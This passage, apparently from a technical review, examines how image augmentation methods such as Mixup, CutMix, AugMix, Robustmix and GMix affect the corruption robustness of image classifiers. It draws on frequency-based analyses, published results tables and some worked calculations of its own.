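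A test on high-pass filtered pictures supported this reading. The Patch Gaussian network was about as accurate on them as the plain and Cutout networks, while the network trained on whole-image noise did much worse. This is probably because a patch usually leaves part of the picture clean, so the network can still learn from the fine detail there. Gontijo Lopes and colleagues used larger Cutout squares and stronger whole-image noise for the main heat maps than for the accuracy results, to make the differences easier to see.

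Their paper also gives a reason to doubt that softened labels improve corruption robustness. Label smoothing raised the mCE of their ResNet-50, trained for 90 passes through the data, from 75.3 to 76.0. In Chun and colleagues' experiments, which used 300 passes, it lowered mCE by about 3 points.

### AugMix and training on single waves

The AugMix paper includes heat maps for three Wide ResNets trained on CIFAR-10 with plain training, Cutout and AugMix. Hendrycks and colleagues added each Fourier wave in turn to every test image. The plain network was robust to low-frequency waves, but its error exceeded 80% at high frequencies. The Cutout network's map looked similar. The AugMix network was just as robust at low frequencies and made far fewer errors at middle and high frequencies, even though AugMix adds no noise to its training images.

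These maps may not apply to ImageNet. Krishnamachari and colleagues found that plain CIFAR-10 networks are most sensitive to high frequencies, while ImageNet networks are usually most sensitive to middle frequencies. Networks trained on photographs of house numbers are most sensitive to low frequencies.

Soklaski, Yee and Tsiligkaridis (2022) measured AugMix's sensitivity and then tried to remove it in *Fourier-Based Augmentations for Improved Robustness and Uncertainty Calibration*. They added single waves of random frequency, direction and strength to AugMix's list of operations. The table shows errors on CIFAR-10, averaged over four training runs. The wave tests used a norm of 2, half the strength in Yin and colleagues' CIFAR-10 maps.

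| Training | Clean | Average over all waves | Worst single wave | CIFAR-10-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 5.7 | 46 | 88 | 27.0 |
| AugMix | 5.1 | 28 | 83 | 10.9 |
| AugMix with waves | 5.2 | 9 | 15 | 9.9 |

AugMix reduced the average wave error by 18 points and the error on CIFAR-10-C by 16. Adding waves to the training images reduced the wave error by another 19 points but the CIFAR-10-C error by only 1. The AugMix network made fewer than half as many errors on CIFAR-10-C as the plain network, but it was almost as vulnerable to the worst wave. Sensitivity to single waves therefore poorly predicts how much a network's corruption robustness will improve. Soklaski and colleagues themselves ask how reliable the Fourier view of robustness is.

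The average gain is small, but the gains on some corruptions are larger. On CIFAR-100-C at the highest severity, training on waves raised accuracy by more than 10 points for several noise and digital corruptions but lowered it for impulse noise and contrast.

Adding waves to training images brought a larger gain on ImageNet. Vaish, Wang and Strisciuglio (2024), in *Fourier-basis Functions to Bridge Augmentation Gap*, add a different random wave to each colour channel, with strong waves less likely than weak ones. The network trains on both these images and its usual ones, and the loss is the average of the classification losses on the two sets. They tested the method on ResNets and on CCT, a transformer that begins with convolutional layers.

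| Training | Clean accuracy | mCE on ImageNet-C | mCE on ImageNet-C-bar |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, plain | 75.6 | 76.7 | 79.4 |
| ResNet-50, waves | 76.5 | 68.0 | 69.4 |
| ResNet-50, AugMix | 74.7 | 72.0 | 73.3 |
| ResNet-50, AugMix and waves | 75.6 | 62.9 | 64.0 |
| CCT, Mixup and CutMix | 76.4 | 70.7 | 65.6 |
| CCT, Mixup, CutMix and waves | 76.9 | 61.0 | 55.4 |

Waves lowered the mCE by about 9 points on both plain and AugMix-trained ResNet-50s, so they seem to add something that AugMix lacks. The gains were especially large on noise. ImageNet-C-bar includes single-frequency patterns and concentric waves, so part of the improvement there may come from their similarity to the training images. But the ResNet-50 improved almost as much on ImageNet-C, which contains neither.

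Exposure to every frequency was not enough to make a ResNet-18 robust on ImageNet. ResNets contain batch normalization layers, which rescale the network's internal values using averages over a group of training pictures. Added waves distort these averages, so Vaish and colleagues gave the wave pictures a separate set of normalization layers, which the network doesn't use at test time. Without these layers and the second loss, training on wave pictures barely changed the ResNet-18's mCE, from 84.7 to 84.4, and lowered its clean accuracy from 68.9% to 66.7%. With them, the mCE was 81.0 and the clean accuracy 68.2%.

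### What the measurements suggest about Mixup and CutMix

Yin and colleagues did not test Mixup or CutMix, and the AugMix heat maps don't include them either. A search found no published heat maps of networks trained with Mixup alone or CutMix alone, though some may exist. The closest are Vaish and colleagues' heat maps of CCT, which was trained on a mixture of Mixup and CutMix images. Like the plain ResNet-18, CCT was sensitive to both low and middle-to-high frequencies. Vaish and colleagues did not train a CCT without mixing, so their maps can't show what Mixup and CutMix contributed.

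Indirect evidence from individual corruptions suggests that Mixup doesn't simply shift networks towards coarse or fine detail. *FMix* (2020) reports that a Mixup network was more accurate than CutMix and plain networks on images with added uniform noise. A shift towards coarse detail could explain this, but it should also help with blur and do harm in fog and at low contrast, as the low-pass filter did. In the PixMix comparison, Mixup helped more in fog and at low contrast than with blur. A shift towards fine detail doesn't fit either, because Mixup also helped with noise.

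CutMix fits a simple pattern more closely. The table compares the high-pass filter in Yin and colleagues' ImageNet experiment with CutMix in the published networks that Erichson and colleagues tested. Both columns show the change in accuracy relative to plain training, in percentage points.

| Corruption | High-pass filter | CutMix |
|---|---|---|
| Fog | +7.4 | +4.5 |
| Pixelation | −5.9 | −8.4 |
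| JPEG compression | −2.4 | −2.2 |
| Frosted glass blur | −7.3 | −1.4 |
| Three kinds of noise | −4.6 to −5.1 | +4.6 to +7.1 |

On the first four corruptions, CutMix changed accuracy in the same direction as the high-pass filter, as it would if it made networks rely more on fine detail. On noise, it changed accuracy in the opposite direction from the filter. However, CutMix reduced robustness to noise in the 2019 ImageNet test and on CIFAR-10, which would fit the pattern better. Because there are so few corruptions and the training histories differ so much, the resemblance could also be a coincidence.

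## Whether Mixup makes networks rely more on fine detail

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2019) concluded in *High-frequency Component Helps Explain the Generalization of Convolutional Neural Networks* that Mixup leads a network to pick up much more high-frequency content, and that this probably explains its gain in accuracy. Papers that explain robustness by frequency often cite this result. But if Mixup networks depended on fine detail in this way, noise should harm them more than it harms networks trained without Mixup, and in most corruption tests it harms them less.

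### The experiment behind the claim

Wang and colleagues start from the idea that people label pictures by their coarse content, whereas a network can also learn any fine pattern that tends to occur with a label. To find out which parts a network uses, they split each picture into two that add up to the original. They take the picture's Fourier transform, with the lowest frequencies at the centre, and choose a radius r. The low-pass picture keeps every component within distance r of the centre, and the high-pass picture keeps the rest.

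The low-pass version of a CIFAR-10 picture contains about 5% of the components at a radius of 4 and about 79% at a radius of 16. For a radius of 12, Wang and colleagues show eight test pictures that a ResNet-18 classified correctly from the high-pass version but wrongly from the low-pass version, although the low-pass version looks almost identical to the original.

To test Mixup, they trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for 100 passes through the data, using the Adam optimizer, batches of 100 pictures and α = 0.5. Throughout training, they plotted accuracy on ordinary pictures and on low-pass and high-pass versions at several radii. They report that the network trained with Mixup reached a similar overall accuracy to one trained without it, but captured much more of the high-frequency content.

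The paper gives no figures for this comparison, and it attributes a "performance gain" to fine detail after describing the accuracy as similar. Even with a clear gain, the curves could show only that accuracy and the use of fine detail rose together. The paper argues that Mixup does nothing explicit to encourage the use of low frequencies, but it does nothing explicit to encourage the use of high ones either.

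The training set-up also differs from those in the corruption tests. The plain ResNet-18 had a clean accuracy of only 85.6%, compared with about 95% for plain CIFAR-10 networks in the AugMix paper. It apparently had no batch normalization, because Wang and colleagues tested adding it separately. Batch normalization increased the use of both coarse and fine detail. Networks trained with ordinary stochastic gradient descent also captured more high-frequency content than those trained with Adam or three other methods. Mixup's effect in a standard network could therefore be larger, smaller or absent.

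Wang and colleagues were mainly interested in adversarial robustness and did not test the Mixup network on noise, blur or fog. They concluded that methods such as Mixup "may" encourage networks to use high frequencies.

*What Do Adversarially trained Neural Networks Focus* (Huang, Tao and colleagues, 2022) states the claim more firmly and extends it to CutMix, citing Wang and colleagues, whose comparison did not include CutMix. Huang and colleagues combined adversarial training with each method on CIFAR-10. Accuracy under a strong attack was 42.1% without mixing and between 39.9% and 40.9% with Mixup or CutMix. They argue that accuracy fell because mixing draws networks towards fine detail, whereas adversarially trained networks depend on coarse detail. However, their frequency measurements compare adversarial with plain training and include no network trained with mixing.

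### Using fine detail and failing when it is disturbed

A network that can classify pictures from fine detail alone may still classify them correctly when that detail is disturbed, because it may also be able to use coarse detail. High-pass pictures test whether a network can classify from fine detail alone, while noise tests how well it copes when fine detail is disturbed and most coarse detail is left intact. Hendrycks and colleagues' heat maps for AugMix also measure the effect of disturbance, so they cannot be compared directly with Wang and colleagues' curves.

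Mixup could therefore increase the use of fine detail and still improve robustness to noise. The PixMix comparison did find that Mixup improves robustness to noise. Patch Gaussian made networks less sensitive to high-frequency waves while keeping them able to use fine detail, so the combination is possible.

*FMix* explains Mixup's results on noise differently. It describes Mixup as a limited form of adversarial training, because blending teaches the network to classify pictures similar to those that added noise produces, but reports that this benefit does not extend to robustness in general. The paper also measures how much a network's early features contribute to its decisions. The averages over five CIFAR-10 networks each were 162 for Mixup, 146 for plain training and 131 for CutMix. Early layers usually respond to simple local patterns such as edges, so the result fits loosely with Wang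 and colleagues' claim, but the measure does not separate coarse from fine detail.

ImageNet networks that are better at using fine detail tend to be more robust to corruptions. Gavrikov and Keuper (2024), in *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?*, tested 48 ResNet-50s that differed only in how they were trained. They divided each network's accuracy on filtered images by its clean accuracy, then averaged the result over four filter strengths. A low-pass score of 0.63 means the network kept an average of 63% of its clean accuracy on images with only coarse detail. The table shows five of the networks, with accuracies in percent. The ImageNet-C figures cover all 19 corruptions.

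| Training | Low-pass score | High-pass score | Clean accuracy | Accuracy on ImageNet-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.63 | 0.01 | 76.2 | 41.1 |
| Mild adversarial | 0.73 | 0.00 | 73.7 | 40.1 |
| AugMix | 0.74 | 0.02 | 77.5 | 50.8 |
| AugMix and DeepAugment | 0.84 | 0.09 | 75.8 | 59.5 |
| PyTorch's newer recipe | 0.66 | 0.01 | 80.3 | 50.0 |

DeepAugment uses image-to-image networks to distort the training pictures. Combined with AugMix, it improved the use of both coarse and fine detail, and the resulting network was the most accurate of the 48 on ImageNet-C. AugMix and mild adversarial training have almost the same low-pass score, but AugMix is 10.7 points more accurate on corrupted pictures and only 3.8 points more accurate on clean ones. Reliance on coarse detail is therefore, by itself, a poor guide to robustness.

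Across all 48 networks, Gavrikov and Keuper found no meaningful correlation between the low-pass score and their combined measure of robustness, which includes ImageNet-C and ImageNet-C-bar. The high-pass score correlated positively with this measure, though the trend levelled off or reversed once a network could use some fine detail. Correlations across such different training methods can't show what caused the robustness.

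None of the 48 networks used Mixup alone. The network trained with PyTorch's newer recipe, which includes both Mixup and CutMix, has the same high-pass score as the plain network after rounding. That gives no sign of a large shift towards fine detail on ImageNet, but the recipe also changes much else about training.

*Improving Vision Transformers by Revisiting High-frequency Components* (Bai, Yuan and colleagues, 2022) compares mixing methods on filtered ImageNet pictures. It studies vision transformers, which cut a picture into small squares and learn how the squares relate. Clean accuracy was 76.7% with plain training, 78.8% with RandAugment (random operations such as rotation), 79.9% with Mixup and 80.8% with CutMix. On low-pass pictures, CutMix brought the largest improvement and RandAugment the smallest, and the order was reversed on high-pass pictures.

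CutMix thus increased the use of coarse detail the most. Bai and colleagues attribute this to CutMix replacing part of the picture, which makes the network use the wider context. The result contradicts the claim that CutMix, like Mixup, makes networks rely more on fine detail, at least for transformers. It also weakens the comparison between CutMix and a high-pass filter, which was based on four corruptions and convolutional networks. The result is less decisive for Mixup, because a method that helps less than RandAugment on high-pass pictures can still help more than plain training.

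### How blending lowers contrast

A different property of Mixup may explain some of its gains. The following calculation does not come from any of the cited papers. The Fourier transform of a weighted average is the weighted average of the transforms, so a Mixup picture contains no frequency that was absent from both originals. If a wave has strength A in one picture and B in the other, its power in the blend is

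|λA + (1 − λ)B|² = λ²|A|² + (1 − λ)²|B|² + a cross term

The cross term is positive when the two waves line up and negative when they oppose each other. For unrelated pictures it averages out to about zero. If both pictures have similar power P at that frequency, the blend has

[λ² + (1 − λ)²] · P

At λ = 0.5 this is half of P. The same factor applies to every frequency except the constant part, the average brightness. The blend's average brightness is the mean of the two pictures' averages, so on average it matches that of ordinary photographs. Contrast, measured as the standard deviation of the pixel values, falls to √0.5, or about 71%, of its original value. For example, two unrelated pictures with a standard deviation of 60 brightness levels give a blend with about 42.

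Mixing weights other than λ = 0.5 lower contrast less. At λ = 0.9, contrast is still 91% of the original. Averaging the power over all weights and taking the square root gives about 82% for α = 1 and 93% for α = 0.2, so the effect is weak at α = 0.2, the setting often used on ImageNet.

Blending reduces power by the same factor at all frequencies above zero, so it does not change the balance between coarse and fine detail. If Mixup makes networks use more fine detail, the reason must be what they learn from the blends. One possible explanation is that outlines from two overlaid pictures are easier to tell apart than their overlapping areas of light and shade, but none of these studies tested this.

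Mixup lowers contrast, which is consistent with its large gains on the contrast and fog corruptions in the PixMix comparison. The 71% figure understates how closely Mixup resembles these corruptions, because each original image fades more than the blend as a whole. At λ = 0.5, each image keeps only half its contrast, and the network must still recognize both.

In the adapted copy of the corruption code in yamle, a Python library, the contrast corruption reduces each pixel's distance from the picture's average to 40% at the mildest severity and 5% at the worst. This is the same as blending the photograph with a flat picture of its own average colour, with λ falling from 0.4 to 0.05. Fog is also a weighted average, of the photograph and a cloudy fractal pattern. If the photograph contains a fully bright pixel, the photograph's weight falls from 0.4 in the lightest fog to 0.25 in the thickest.

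None of this proves that fading causes the gains, and fading does not explain why Mixup helps with noise. CutMix also improved accuracy on foggy images in the networks that Erichson and colleagues tested, even though the pasted rectangle and its surroundings both keep their full contrast.

*Between-class Learning for Image Classification* (Tokozume, Ushiku and Harada, 2017) proposed almost the same blending as Mixup, but one version also subtracted each picture's average and divided the blend by √(λ² + (1 − λ)²). The division cancels the loss of contrast calculated above. With an 11-layer network, these two changes lowered clean error from 5.45% to 5.17% on CIFAR-10 and from 24.25% to 23.72% on CIFAR-100, averaged over ten runs. Lower contrast therefore does not explain why blending improves clean accuracy. Tokozume and colleagues did not test corrupted pictures. If the same correction shrank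 Mixup's gains on contrast and fog, fading would be a likely cause of those gains.

### Robustmix, which favours coarse detail

Ngnawé, Heek and colleagues (2023), in *Robustmix*, took Wang and colleagues' account as their starting point and changed Mixup to make networks rely more on low frequencies. Robustmix blends the coarse and fine parts of two pictures a and b with separate weights:

x = Low(λ_L·a + (1 − λ_L)·b) + High(λ_H·a + (1 − λ_H)·b)

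Low and High are filters that divide the frequencies at a cutoff c, which the method draws at random for each batch of pictures. It draws λ_L and λ_H independently from the same Beta distribution as Mixup. The label is

y = λ_c·[λ_L·y_a + (1 − λ_L)·y_b] + (1 − λ_c)·[λ_H·y_a + (1 − λ_H)·y_b]

where y_a and y_b are the two pictures' labels and λ_c is the share of the pictures' energy that lies below the cutoff. Photographs have most of their energy at low frequencies, so λ_c is usually close to 1 and the coarse part largely determines the label.

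Suppose that a blend takes 80% of its coarse detail from an image of a boathouse and 90% of its fine detail from an image of a dog, and that 95% of the energy is below the cutoff. The boathouse's share of the label is 0.95 × 0.8 + 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.765, so the network learns to answer mainly "boathouse" even though most of the fine detail shows a dog.

Ngnawé and colleagues tested Robustmix on ImageNet with a ResNet-50 trained for 600 passes through the training data and with EfficientNets, a family of convolutional networks of increasing size.

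| Network | Clean accuracy: plain | Mixup | Robustmix | mCE: plain | Mixup | Robustmix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 76.3 | 78.2 | 77.1 | 78.1 | 67.5 | 61.2 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 76.8 | 77.1 | 76.8 | 72.4 | 68.3 | 61.9 |
| EfficientNet-B1 | 78.1 | 78.9 | 78.7 | 69.4 | 64.7 | 57.8 |
| EfficientNet-B5 | 82.7 | 83.3 | 83.3 | 65.6 | 58.9 | 51.7 |

On the ResNet-50, Robustmix lowered the mCE by 6.3 points more than Mixup did, but Mixup raised clean accuracy by 1.9 points, compared with 0.8 for Robustmix. On the largest network in the table, the accuracy gap disappeared, while Robustmix's lead in mCE grew to 7.2 points.

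Mixup lowered the ResNet-50's mCE by 10.6 points, nearly twice the reduction in the 2019 test and the PixMix comparison. After 200 training passes, the Mixup network's mCE was 68.1, close to the 68.4 that AugMix reached in its original paper. Tripling the training to 600 passes made the plain network slightly worse on corrupted pictures (its mCE rose from 76.9 to 78.1) and the Mixup network slightly better.

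The most informative result comes from simplified versions of Robustmix on the ResNet-50. In one, Ngnawé and colleagues weighted the labels by the cutoff c instead of by energy, which gives fine detail much more influence on the labels. In two others, they took all the coarse detail from one picture and all the fine detail from the other.

| Version | Label weighting | Clean accuracy | mCE |
|---|---|---|---|
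| Blends within each band (full Robustmix) | Energy | 77.1 | 61.2 |
| Blends within each band | Cutoff | 77.6 | 67.7 |
| One picture per band | Energy | 68.6 | 75.3 |
| One picture per band | Cutoff | 74.8 | 77.5 |

The first two versions train on the same kind of pictures and differ only in their labels. Weighting by energy lowered the mCE by 6.5 points and clean accuracy by 0.5 points. Without it, Robustmix was no better than Mixup on corrupted pictures, so blending the bands separately is not enough. This comparison is good evidence that teaching a network to give less weight to fine detail can improve corruption robustness with a small loss of clean accuracy. The other two versions show that energy-weighted labels are not enough either, since using them without blending inside each band reduced clean accuracy to 68.6%.

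When Ngnawé and colleagues removed high frequencies from the test pictures, the Robustmix network kept more of its accuracy than the Mixup network, as intended. They also measured shape bias, using 1,280 pictures that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a bear with the surface of a clock. An answer counts as correct if it names either the shape or the texture, and shape bias is the percentage of correct answers that name the shape.

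| Network | Plain | Mixup | Robustmix |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 19.3 | 22.7 | 37.0 |
| EfficientNet-B5 | 44.4 | 48.3 | 66.1 |

Mixup slightly raised shape bias on both networks. Texture is mostly fine detail, so shape bias would probably have fallen if Mixup had made the networks rely much more on fine detail. But shape bias is only a rough substitute for a frequency test. Gavrikov and Keuper found a correlation of 0.66 between shape bias and the low-pass score, but a network trained on images with misleading textures had a very high shape bias (81%) and a lower low-pass score than the plain network.

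The Robustmix experiments do not settle whether Mixup makes networks rely more on fine detail than plain training does. They show that a Mixup network becomes more robust when its training discourages that reliance, which could be just as true if Mixup had left the reliance unchanged or even reduced it. The mCE also combines all 15 corruptions, so it does not show which ones improved. If a shift towards coarse detail explains the gain, the improvement should be mostly on noise and blur, with little gain or even a loss on fog and contrast.

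## The sharp borders in CutMix images

Unlike Mixup, CutMix leaves an abrupt border around every rectangle it pastes into a training image. Several research groups suspect that these borders do harm, and softening or reshaping them does seem to restore some corruption robustness. But in one ImageNet-C comparison, a method with no borders closed only about a quarter of the gap between CutMix and Mixup.

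### Two ways a border could do harm

*SmoothMix* (Lee, Zaheer and colleagues, 2020) calls this the "strong-edge" problem and raises two concerns about methods that remove or replace part of an image. The sudden change in pixel values may disturb convolution, which computes each output from a small block of neighbouring pixels. The network may also learn to rely on the edge, which has nothing to do with the objects shown. *VoronoiPatches* (2022) repeats the second concern.

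These worries lead to two hypotheses that predict different losses. According to the clue hypothesis, the network learns to find the pasted rectangle because its size reveals the proportions of the label. Ordinary photographs contain no such rectangle, so this would reduce clean accuracy very little. But a corruption that creates straight edges might make the network split its prediction between two classes when the picture shows only one. CutMix should therefore do badly on pixelation, which turns a picture into small squares, and on JPEG compression, which can leave visible edges between blocks of 8 by 8 pixels, but it should not do especially badly on noise.

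According to the fine-detail hypothesis, training on so many sharp edges makes the network more sensitive to high frequencies in general. If so, noise should harm accuracy more than other corruptions do, and curved borders should be as harmful as straight ones.

CutMix's results fit neither hypothesis well. It reduced robustness to noise and digital corruptions in the 2019 ImageNet test. But it improved robustness to noise in the networks Erichson and colleagues tested, and to the checkerboard corruption, which is full of straight edges, in the PixMix comparison.

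Work on object detection gives some evidence that networks respond to pasted edges. *Cut, Paste and Learn* (Dwibedi et al., 2017) trained detectors on images made by pasting cut-out objects onto backgrounds. Blending the objects' edges improved the detectors, even though the blended images still looked imperfect. The paper also used copies of the same scene that differed only in the type of blending, so that the detectors would learn to ignore the edges. However, pasted edges are more useful to a detector than to a CutMix classifier, because they mark the object the detector has to find.

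### The frequencies a border adds

The CutMix formula can be rewritten as

x = b + M·(a − b)

where the mask M is 1 wherever picture a remains and 0 inside the rectangle. The Fourier transform turns pixel-by-pixel multiplication into convolution, so the transform of the mixed picture is

X = B + (M̂ ∗ D)/n

B, M̂ and D are the transforms of b, the mask and a − b, the star stands for convolution, and n is the number of pixels. The convolution spreads each wave in a − b into other frequencies, in a pattern that depends on the mask. Mixup's mask has the same value everywhere, so its transform is zero except at frequency zero and nothing spreads. The transform of CutMix's rectangular mask extends to the highest frequencies.

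One flat picture has the value 0.8 everywhere and another has 0.2, so a row of eight pixels from either contains no waves. The table shows the strength of the waves in three mixtures of the two rows.

| Mixture | Pixel values | First frequency | Third frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| CutMix, half and half | 0.8, 0.8, 0.8, 0.8, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 | 1.57 | 0.65 |
| The same with softened borders | 0.7, 0.8, 0.8, 0.7, 0.3, 0.2, 0.2, 0.3 | 1.41 | 0.28 |
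| Mixup, λ = 0.5 | 0.5 throughout | 0 | 0 |

The CutMix row contains waves that neither original had. At the first frequency, the mask has a strength of 2.61, and multiplying this by the 0.6 difference between the pictures gives 1.57. The transform treats the row as repeating, so the row has a second border where the last pixel meets the first. Slightly softening both borders reduces the strength at the first frequency by 10% and at the third by 57%, which removes much of the fine detail but keeps most of the coarse contrast between the two halves.

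Pasted borders don't necessarily give CutMix images an unnatural amount of fine detail. Photographs are also full of edges, and the amplitude of their waves falls roughly in proportion to one over the frequency, which is about the same rate as for a single sharp step. A pasted border is unusual mainly because it is perfectly straight, exactly horizontal or vertical, and doesn't follow the outlines of the objects.

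The border is also a small part of the picture. A patch of 112 by 112 pixels inside a 224 by 224 picture separates 448 of about 100,000 pairs of neighbouring pixels. On a CIFAR picture, a patch of the same proportions separates 64 of 1,984 pairs, about seven times the share. This larger share might help explain why CutMix's clearest losses were on CIFAR, although its results there varied a lot between networks.

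Most convolutions also miss the border. A ResNet-50's first layer applies its filters to blocks of 7 by 7 pixels, and only about 5% of these blocks would overlap the border of that 112-pixel patch. The *FMix* paper describes this as an advantage of CutMix, because each convolutional unit generally encodes information from only one of the two pictures.

### SmoothMix

To soften the borders, Lee and colleagues replaced the hard mask with a gradual one. Their method, SmoothMix, uses the CutMix formula, but each mask value can lie anywhere between 0 and 1, and the label weight λ is the mask's average over the whole picture. *An overview of mixing augmentation methods and augmentation strategies* (Lewy and Mańdziuk, 2021) describes a patch whose weight rises gradually from 0 at its edge to 1 at its centre. Lee and colleagues tried square and circular masks. According to *Survey* (Naveed, Anwar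 and colleagues, 2021), circular masks with a Gaussian (bell-shaped) profile worked best.

Lee and colleagues report that SmoothMix achieves state-of-the-art clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, and superior results on CIFAR-100-C and ImageNet-C. Both hypotheses predict these results, but besides removing the border, SmoothMix makes the patch round and turns much of it into a weighted average of two pictures. Mixup blends pictures this way across the whole image and improves corruption robustness, so part of SmoothMix's gain could come from blending rather than from removing the border.

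### HMix and GMix

In *A Unified Analysis of Mixed Sample Data Augmentation*, Park, Yun and Chun (2022) compared two further compromises between CutMix and Mixup.

HMix pastes a smaller rectangle and blends the two pictures everywhere else. A setting r controls how much smaller. The rectangle covers a share (1 − λ)r of the picture, and outside it the first picture has the weight

λ / (1 − (1 − λ)r)

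The first picture's average weight stays at λ. With λ = 0.75 and r = 0.75, the value Park and colleagues used on ImageNet, CutMix's 112-pixel square shrinks to 97 pixels, and the area around it becomes a blend of 92% first picture and 8% second. The border is still a sharp rectangle, and the change in pixel values across it is 92% as large as in CutMix. Averaged over all values of λ, the change is about 72% as large.

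GMix has no border. It picks a random point and gives the second picture a weight that fades with the distance d from that point:

exp(−πd² / (2(1 − λ)S²))

S is the side length of the picture. With λ = 0.75 and S = 224, the second picture has full weight at the point, 68% at 56 pixels from it and 21% at 112 pixels. Park and colleagues chose this smooth mask because they thought the boundary in CutMix pictures was implausible.

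They trained a ResNet-50 for 300 passes through ImageNet with each method. The table gives accuracies in percent. The last column gives accuracy on pictures with the centre hidden.

| Training | Sharp border | Clean | ImageNet-C | Centre hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | No | 75.68 | 42.57 | 55.26 |
| Mixup | No | 77.78 | 51.73 | 60.34 |
| CutMix | Yes | 78.04 | 44.18 | 71.51 |
| HMix | Yes, but weaker | 78.38 | 46.37 | 71.13 |
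| GMix | No | 78.13 | 45.97 | 62.76 |

GMix, which removes CutMix's sharp border, was 1.79 points more accurate than CutMix on corrupted images, with nearly the same clean accuracy. But Mixup was 7.55 points more accurate than CutMix on corrupted images, so removing the border closed only 24% of the gap. HMix closed 29% of the gap while keeping a sharp rectangle.

If the border were the main problem, GMix should have clearly beaten HMix. Park and colleagues report only one ImageNet result per method, so the 0.40-point difference between HMix and GMix could easily be chance. Both methods blend images over a large part of the picture, which is a simpler explanation for their similar gains. The border might still have a small effect, or a larger one hidden by other drawbacks of GMix.

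GMix also changes how much of each picture is visible. Under the published formula with λ = 0.75, the second picture makes up about 43% of the mixture when the random point is at the centre and 12% when it is in a corner. Its average share is 30%, but the label gives it only 25%. At this setting, CutMix leaves three quarters of the first picture untouched, whereas GMix alters almost all of it.

Softening is a disadvantage on the hidden-centre test. CutMix raised accuracy on these pictures by 16.25 points over plain training, HMix by 15.87 and GMix by only 7.50. In both CutMix and HMix training, a sharp-edged rectangle completely hides part of the first picture, as in the test. The result doesn't show whether the complete hiding or the sharp edge matters more.

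CutMix's gain in clean accuracy does not seem to depend on the sharp border. On CIFAR-100, GMix was more accurate than CutMix on all five networks that Park and colleagues trained, by 0.22 to 1.36 points, averaged over three runs each. With one of these networks, they also varied HMix's r from 0 (ordinary Mixup) to 1 (ordinary CutMix). Clean accuracy was 77.21% at r = 0, peaked at 79.43% at 0.75 and fell to 78.66% at 1. Their ImageNet-C results cover only one value of r, so they don't show whether robustness falls steadily as the rectangle becomes more distinct.

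### Distance between pixels as an alternative explanation

Park and colleagues do not attribute the ImageNet-C results to borders. Their explanation depends on how often two pixels j and k come from the second picture together, which they measure with

E[(1 − M_j)(1 − M_k)]

where E is the average over all possible masks. For Mixup at λ = 0.5 this is 0.25 for every pair of pixels. CutMix usually replaces neighbouring pixels together and distant ones separately, so its value is high for close pairs and low for distant ones. GMix falls more gently, from 0.5 for adjacent pixels to 0.34 at half the picture's width and 0.10 at the full width.

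"A Unified Analysis of Mixed Sample Data Augmentation: A Loss Function Perspective" extends to CutMix the earlier result that Mixup acts like a penalty on the network's sensitivity to its input. It shows that how the images are mixed sets the strength of the penalty for each pair of pixels. This led to the hypothesis that CutMix suits tasks where relations between nearby pixels matter most, and Mixup suits tasks where distant relations matter more. Noise and similar corruptions damage local detail, so Mixup should do best on ImageNet-C and CutMix worst, with HMix and GMix between them, and the paper's experiments found this order.

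Another test of the idea used clean images from 100 ImageNet classes. When training crops covered most of each photograph, so that objects appeared small, CutMix reached 64.4% accuracy and Mixup 58.3%. When the crops were small and objects filled more of the frame, Mixup did slightly better, with 67.7% to CutMix's 67.0%.

This explanation has a weak step, because a stronger penalty on sensitivity to nearby pixels could just as well make a network rely less on local detail, which should help it cope with noise. Park and colleagues also approximate mixing as a small change to the first picture, and they checked the approximation only on a simple classifier with two-dimensional data. The order of the methods on ImageNet-C is equally consistent with their account and with the idea that more blending brings more robustness.

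### FMix bends the border but keeps it sharp

FMix makes it possible to study the border's shape separately from its sharpness. It starts with random noise in the Fourier domain and divides each component by its frequency cubed, which leaves mostly coarse waves. It transforms the result back into a cloudy grey image, then makes a mask by setting the brightest fraction λ of that image's pixels to 1 and the rest to 0. The mask has irregular blobs with curved outlines, but each pixel in the mixed image still comes entirely from one source image, so the border is as abrupt as in CutMix.

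*FMix* argues for replacing CutMix's rectangles with irregular masks because these allow many more different mixtures and because the square edge in every CutMix image probably distorts the data. Clean accuracy changed little on CIFAR-100, where a ResNet-18 reached 79.85% with FMix and 79.51% with CutMix. On TinyImageNet, CutMix did better, reaching 64.08% compared with 61.43% for FMix. On ImageNet, a ResNet-101 trained for 90 epochs reached 77.42% with FMix, 76.92% with CutMix and 77.28% with plain training.

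The best evidence that straight borders do harm comes from *S²-FracMix*, where FMix beat CutMix by almost four points on CIFAR-100-C. The fine-detail hypothesis predicts no such lead, because FMix's edges are just as sharp. Under adversarial attack, the two networks had almost the same error, 88.35% with FMix and 88.24% with CutMix. FMix's masks are also more varied than CutMix's, which could explain its lead on CIFAR-100-C just as well as their curved outlines do. The clue hypothesis predicts that the lead comes mostly from pixelation and JPEG compression, but the published comparison can't test this because it gives only the average over all corruptions.

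Curved outlines like those in FMix do not seem to be enough to protect against noise. *RandoMix* (2022) describes tests of a Wide ResNet on CIFAR-100 in which Mixup resisted noise better than CutMix, FMix and ResizeMix, a method that shrinks a whole picture and pastes it onto another. The three pasting methods did better than Mixup when part of the picture was hidden.

Another experiment in *FMix* casts doubt on the claim that square borders distort what networks learn. The researchers trained variational autoencoders, networks that compress and reconstruct pictures, on plain and mixed CIFAR-10 pictures, then estimated how much information the compressed versions kept about ordinary test pictures. The score was 78.1 with plain training, 70.4 with Mixup, 83.2 with CutMix and 83.7 with FMix. CutMix scored higher than plain training despite its borders, and its difference from FMix was smaller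 than the variation between runs. Autoencoders do not classify pictures, though, so the borders could still affect what a classifier learns.

### Isolating the border

Other methods that use patches also suggest that a sharp border alone does not reduce corruption robustness. Patch Gaussian adds squares of noise with abrupt edges, yet it improved corruption robustness. Cutout's large loss of robustness on CIFAR-10-C almost disappeared when Gontijo Lopes and colleagues used larger squares, which have longer borders.

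A direct test would keep CutMix's rectangles, positions and labels, and soften only a narrow strip along each border. For a 112-pixel patch, a strip 8 pixels wide covers about 7% of a 224-pixel picture, so the training would otherwise stay almost the same. Dwibedi and colleagues used this kind of control for object detection, with scenes that differed only in blending. No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have done the same for corruption robustness.

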